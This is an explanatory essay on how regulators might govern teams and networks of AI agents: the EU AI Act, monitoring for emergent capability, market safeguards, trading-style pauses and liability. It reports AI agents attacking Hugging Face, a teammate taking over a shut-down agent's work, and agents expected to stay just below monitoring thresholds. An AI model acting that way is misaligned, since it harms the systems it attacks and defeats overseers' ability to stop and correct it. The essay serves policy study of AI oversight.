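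An amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026 helps when agents come from several suppliers. A business that changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. One of these duties, which is directly relevant to groups of agents, requires systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems.

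A separate code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The European Commission describes it as voluntary and says its safety chapter concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, that chapter mainly covers four legal duties: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

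The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has put online, applies to models rather than systems, but it tells developers to consider the systems in which people will foreseeably use a model. Its list of possible sources of risk includes collusion or conflict with other AI systems, access to other models as tools, and the ability to run many copies in parallel. Tech Policy Press calls the code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents.

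The list sets no number of agents at which interaction becomes a concern. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. However, the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". Shutting down one agent may achieve little if a teammate takes over its work, as one did with a shared file during the Hugging Face incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code also requires open-ended tests for emergent properties, including when a model works with tools. A developer that follows the spirit of this requirement would test teams, but one that tested only single agents might still argue that it had complied.

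The code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and allows lighter tests at chosen points during development. About 95% of the agents on the Hugging Face attackers' message board ran an internal research model, so a group of agents can do damage before anyone has to complete the full assessment.

### Testing teams before release

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test whether groups of agents gain dangerous abilities or can get around safeguards that stop a single agent. A developer could repeat its existing tests with teams of several sizes, giving each team a shared record and enough time to use it. Anthropic has run a team of 1,000 agents, so very large groups are possible, although that team worked on a mathematical proof, not a test for dangerous abilities.

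Cost is one obstacle to testing teams of agents. Suppose a test with one agent costs $10,000, and each member of a team uses as much computation as that agent. Repeating the test with ten agents and then with a hundred brings the total to $1.11 million. A few failures prove little, so the developer would also have to repeat each test many times, at further cost. The result also depends on how the team is organised. Wang and colleagues found that the same model did well with a forum and badly with an orchestrator, so a developer that tested only one arrangement could easily miss a dangerous one.

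Agents from different companies will interact after release, and no company can test those interactions alone. Developers may be reluctant to share unreleased models with competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through public AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Watching a network for signs of general intelligence

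An open network of agents has no release date, so there is no obvious moment to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring it continuously for the signs of general intelligence described earlier. Overseers would look for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially if agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They would also map which agents communicate, to find any lasting cluster that could be forming an "intelligence core".

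These signs all have innocent explanations. A jump may come from the release of a better model rather than a change in how agents interact. Heavy traffic may just be overhead, since Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams did far more coordination work than single agents and often performed no better. To rule out these explanations, overseers would have to compare each cluster with the best single agent on the same tasks and budget, which they could not do for every cluster. The map would also be hard to keep accurate, because agents can copy themselves, disappear and restart.

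False alarms are a serious problem when dangers are rare. Suppose ten of a million groups of agents are dangerous, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless groups. It would find nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless groups, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Investigators would need a second, more careful test before they stopped anyone's agents.

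An alarm for sudden jumps can also miss gradual change. If a network's success rate at a dangerous task starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a month, it reaches 50% after 20 months without setting off an alarm that requires a ten-point jump. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend tracking growth rates as well as fixed thresholds.

They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any known threshold, so they propose keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it leaves honest owners unsure how to comply. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the duties and keeping only the details of its checks secret.

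### Well-behaved agents among others

A group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Bariach and Law illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Fewer captains may turn back next time, because those who did earned nothing.

Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent is aligned, meaning that it acts on human values. They expect such swarms because a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole, and because some agents in any shared environment will have different values or none. They therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

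The fishing example supports the second reason better than the first. Ten captains caused the trouble by ignoring a warning, and a fleet of a hundred careful captains would have had no problem. The pricing programs described earlier support the first reason better, since each only seeks profit for its owner but together they can keep prices high. Bariach and Law also say that agents have no equivalent of the fines and reputations that restrain people. That is true, but the agents' owners can be fined and can lose customers, so rules for owners can still influence what agents do.

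### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose to shape the environment with four layers of protection.

| Layer | How it would work | A major difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside and a permanent record of transactions | Every useful connection is also a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Agents must resist attacks and obey an order to stop before they may join | An agent may already have passed work to others when it stops |
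| Monitoring | Software and independent human overseers watch the network, and testers attack it to find weaknesses | Agents may interact too fast for people to follow |
| Regulation | Liability, safety standards, insurance and international agreements apply pressure from outside | Powerful people, or the agents, could take over the central controls |

The market layer would make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent would put down a deposit before accepting a high-stakes job, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating earns an owner $1,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit has to exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Fees could also protect shared records. An agent adding text to a common database would pay more if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because duplicates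 make the database slower and less accurate.

A small tax on messages could discourage agents from flooding others with requests. At a tenth of a cent each, a billion messages would cost $1 million. But the roughly 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident would have cost only about $70, and those agents were trying to pass a test, not to make money. Financial penalties are better suited to commercial agents whose owners pay them.

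Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust together if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. If four independent layers each miss one dangerous event in ten, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if they all rely on the same activity log, and the log is wrong for one event in a hundred, together they would miss about one event in a hundred, which is a hundred times as many. AI overseers that run the same model as the agents they monitor could create the same weakness.

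Many parts of the proposed network do not exist yet. The proposal also assumes that agents will join a controlled market even when they could deal with one another elsewhere. Safety checks take time and money, so Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to command a higher price. That would work only if customers are willing to pay more for certification.

### Pauses and limits on size

Stock exchanges already use temporary trading halts. One interrupted trading on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that automated traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for multi-agent systems in safety-critical areas if their behaviour goes outside set limits. Regulators could also require agents to return to an earlier strategy, learn in smaller steps, or update at different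 times so that they do not all change together.

A pause is easier to trigger on a stock exchange than on an open network. An exchange records every trade and publishes a price, whereas agents can communicate through channels that nobody monitors. OpenAI detected the activity behind the Hugging Face attack about a week after most of the agents had stopped running, so a pause that depended on its staff noticing would have come too late. Stopping every agent can also cause harm if some are running essential services. Tomašev and colleagues would start by slowing particular agents, and even their most drastic step would pause only non-essential activity.

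Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for tighter rules. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The concern is reasonable, since ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million.

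However, the number of agents is a poor measure of what a group can do. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, teams of five had an ability that no single agent showed, and Davenport's limit would have allowed them. A limit of ten would have ruled out both teams that turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. An owner could sometimes avoid a size limit by combining several agents into one with several skills, as Li did. A size limit makes more sense where people must approve each action, because it can then be based on how much they can check.

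### Nobody sees the whole network

A developer knows its own model, and a deployer knows how it uses that model, but neither can see every agent on an open network. The EU code reflects this by requiring developers to document how others build their models into systems, but only as far as the developers know. Hammond and colleagues recommend "ecosystem graphs", which would record how models, data and applications depend on one another. Such a graph could reveal that many apparently separate agents rely on one model and might fail together. It would be less useful for finding groups of agents that formed very recently.

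Agent identifiers could fill part of the gap. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable name and listing it in a central directory with its legal owner. Agents created by other agents would also be linked to an owner. This could have helped Hugging Face, which did not know at first whose model had attacked it. But an attacker has no reason to identify itself, so the system would work only if websites turned away agents without an identifier.

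Better monitoring also reduces privacy. Agents' messages may contain medical details or trade secrets, and even a list of who contacted whom can reveal a company's suppliers. Hammond and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let an owner prove which model it ran, or let a computer process data without decrypting it. These methods can confirm particular facts, but overseers may still need to read messages to understand a group's purpose, because a list of contacts might look much the same whether the agents are planning an attack or proving a theorem.

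Records must also be kept long enough to be useful. The Future of Life Institute's online text of the code warns that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone sees its importance. OpenAI, for example, erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt a system after an outage. A rule requiring companies to keep logs of communication between their own agents would be modest and would not depend on any theory of emergence.

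### Who is liable?

Suppose the four agents that wrote the financial report belong to four companies. One misreads a figure, another uses it in a calculation, and an investor who trusts the report loses $1 million. Hammond and colleagues identify two problems for the investor. First, liability often depends on showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but there is still little case law on what developers and users should expect from agents. Second, if several companies are at fault, a court must divide the responsibility among them.

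The existing rule of joint and several liability can help divide responsibility by letting the investor recover the whole loss from any one liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. It cannot help if every company took reasonable care and the harm came from an interaction that none of them could have foreseen.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from company law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single body. The comparison works well for a lasting team with an owner and assets. A temporary group of agents owned by strangers has no shared assets to pay damages, so the law would have to require insurance or a common fund in advance. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, although they would have little past data for setting prices.

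### Are existing duties enough?

One reply to all these proposals is that new rules for groups are unnecessary, because a developer and a deployer are responsible for almost every agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) maps the duties of agent providers under the AI Act and eight other EU laws. Many of these duties depend on what an agent does in use, not on how its provider classified it before sale, so they apply whether the agent acts alone or with others.

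The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support. One company owned all the attacking agents and ran them on its own systems, so a duty to keep them contained would have covered the whole group. A ban on breaking into other people's computers also applies whether one agent does it or seven hundred do.

Gardhouse and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role, and that agents make all three assumptions less reliable. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay a response, and governments struggle to provide the expertise that enforcement needs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* itself finds that draft technical standards only partly address the problems specific to agents.

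Existing duties are a good basis for regulating groups of agents with one owner, provided regulators make clear that testing covers the group as a whole. They are weaker when independent agents produce a harmful result that no owner chose. For instance, if pricing programs separately learn to keep prices high, a competition authority may find no agreement between the sellers to punish.

### Making rules before emergence can be measured

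Another objection is that it is too early to make rules for emergence. Hammond and colleagues themselves call discussion of emergent agency among advanced AI agents quite speculative. They add that formal methods for detecting emergent capabilities require a lot of computation, have yet to prove useful in practice, and may need information that outsiders cannot get.

The objection is convincing against a law that bases a company's duties on how much emergence is measured. Two accepted formulas gave 0.50 and 0.31 bits of synergy for the same pair of agents, so the company's duties could depend on which formula the regulator chose. Merging a team of agents into one agent with several skills could also remove the measured synergy without making the system less capable.

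If a group of agents succeeds only through more attempts, that is a much less convincing argument against testing the group than against calling its capability emergent. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a group of a stated size, with stated tools and a stated budget, can do something dangerous. A hundred agents that send a hundred times as many fraudulent emails as one agent have no emergent capability, but they defraud more people.

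The right remedy depends on what gives a group of agents its dangerous ability. Blocking messages should remove an ability that depends on communication, but it will do little if the group succeeds through sheer numbers. In that case, the regulator would have to limit how many agents run or how much computation they use. Running the same group with its messages switched off would help show which remedy is likely to work.
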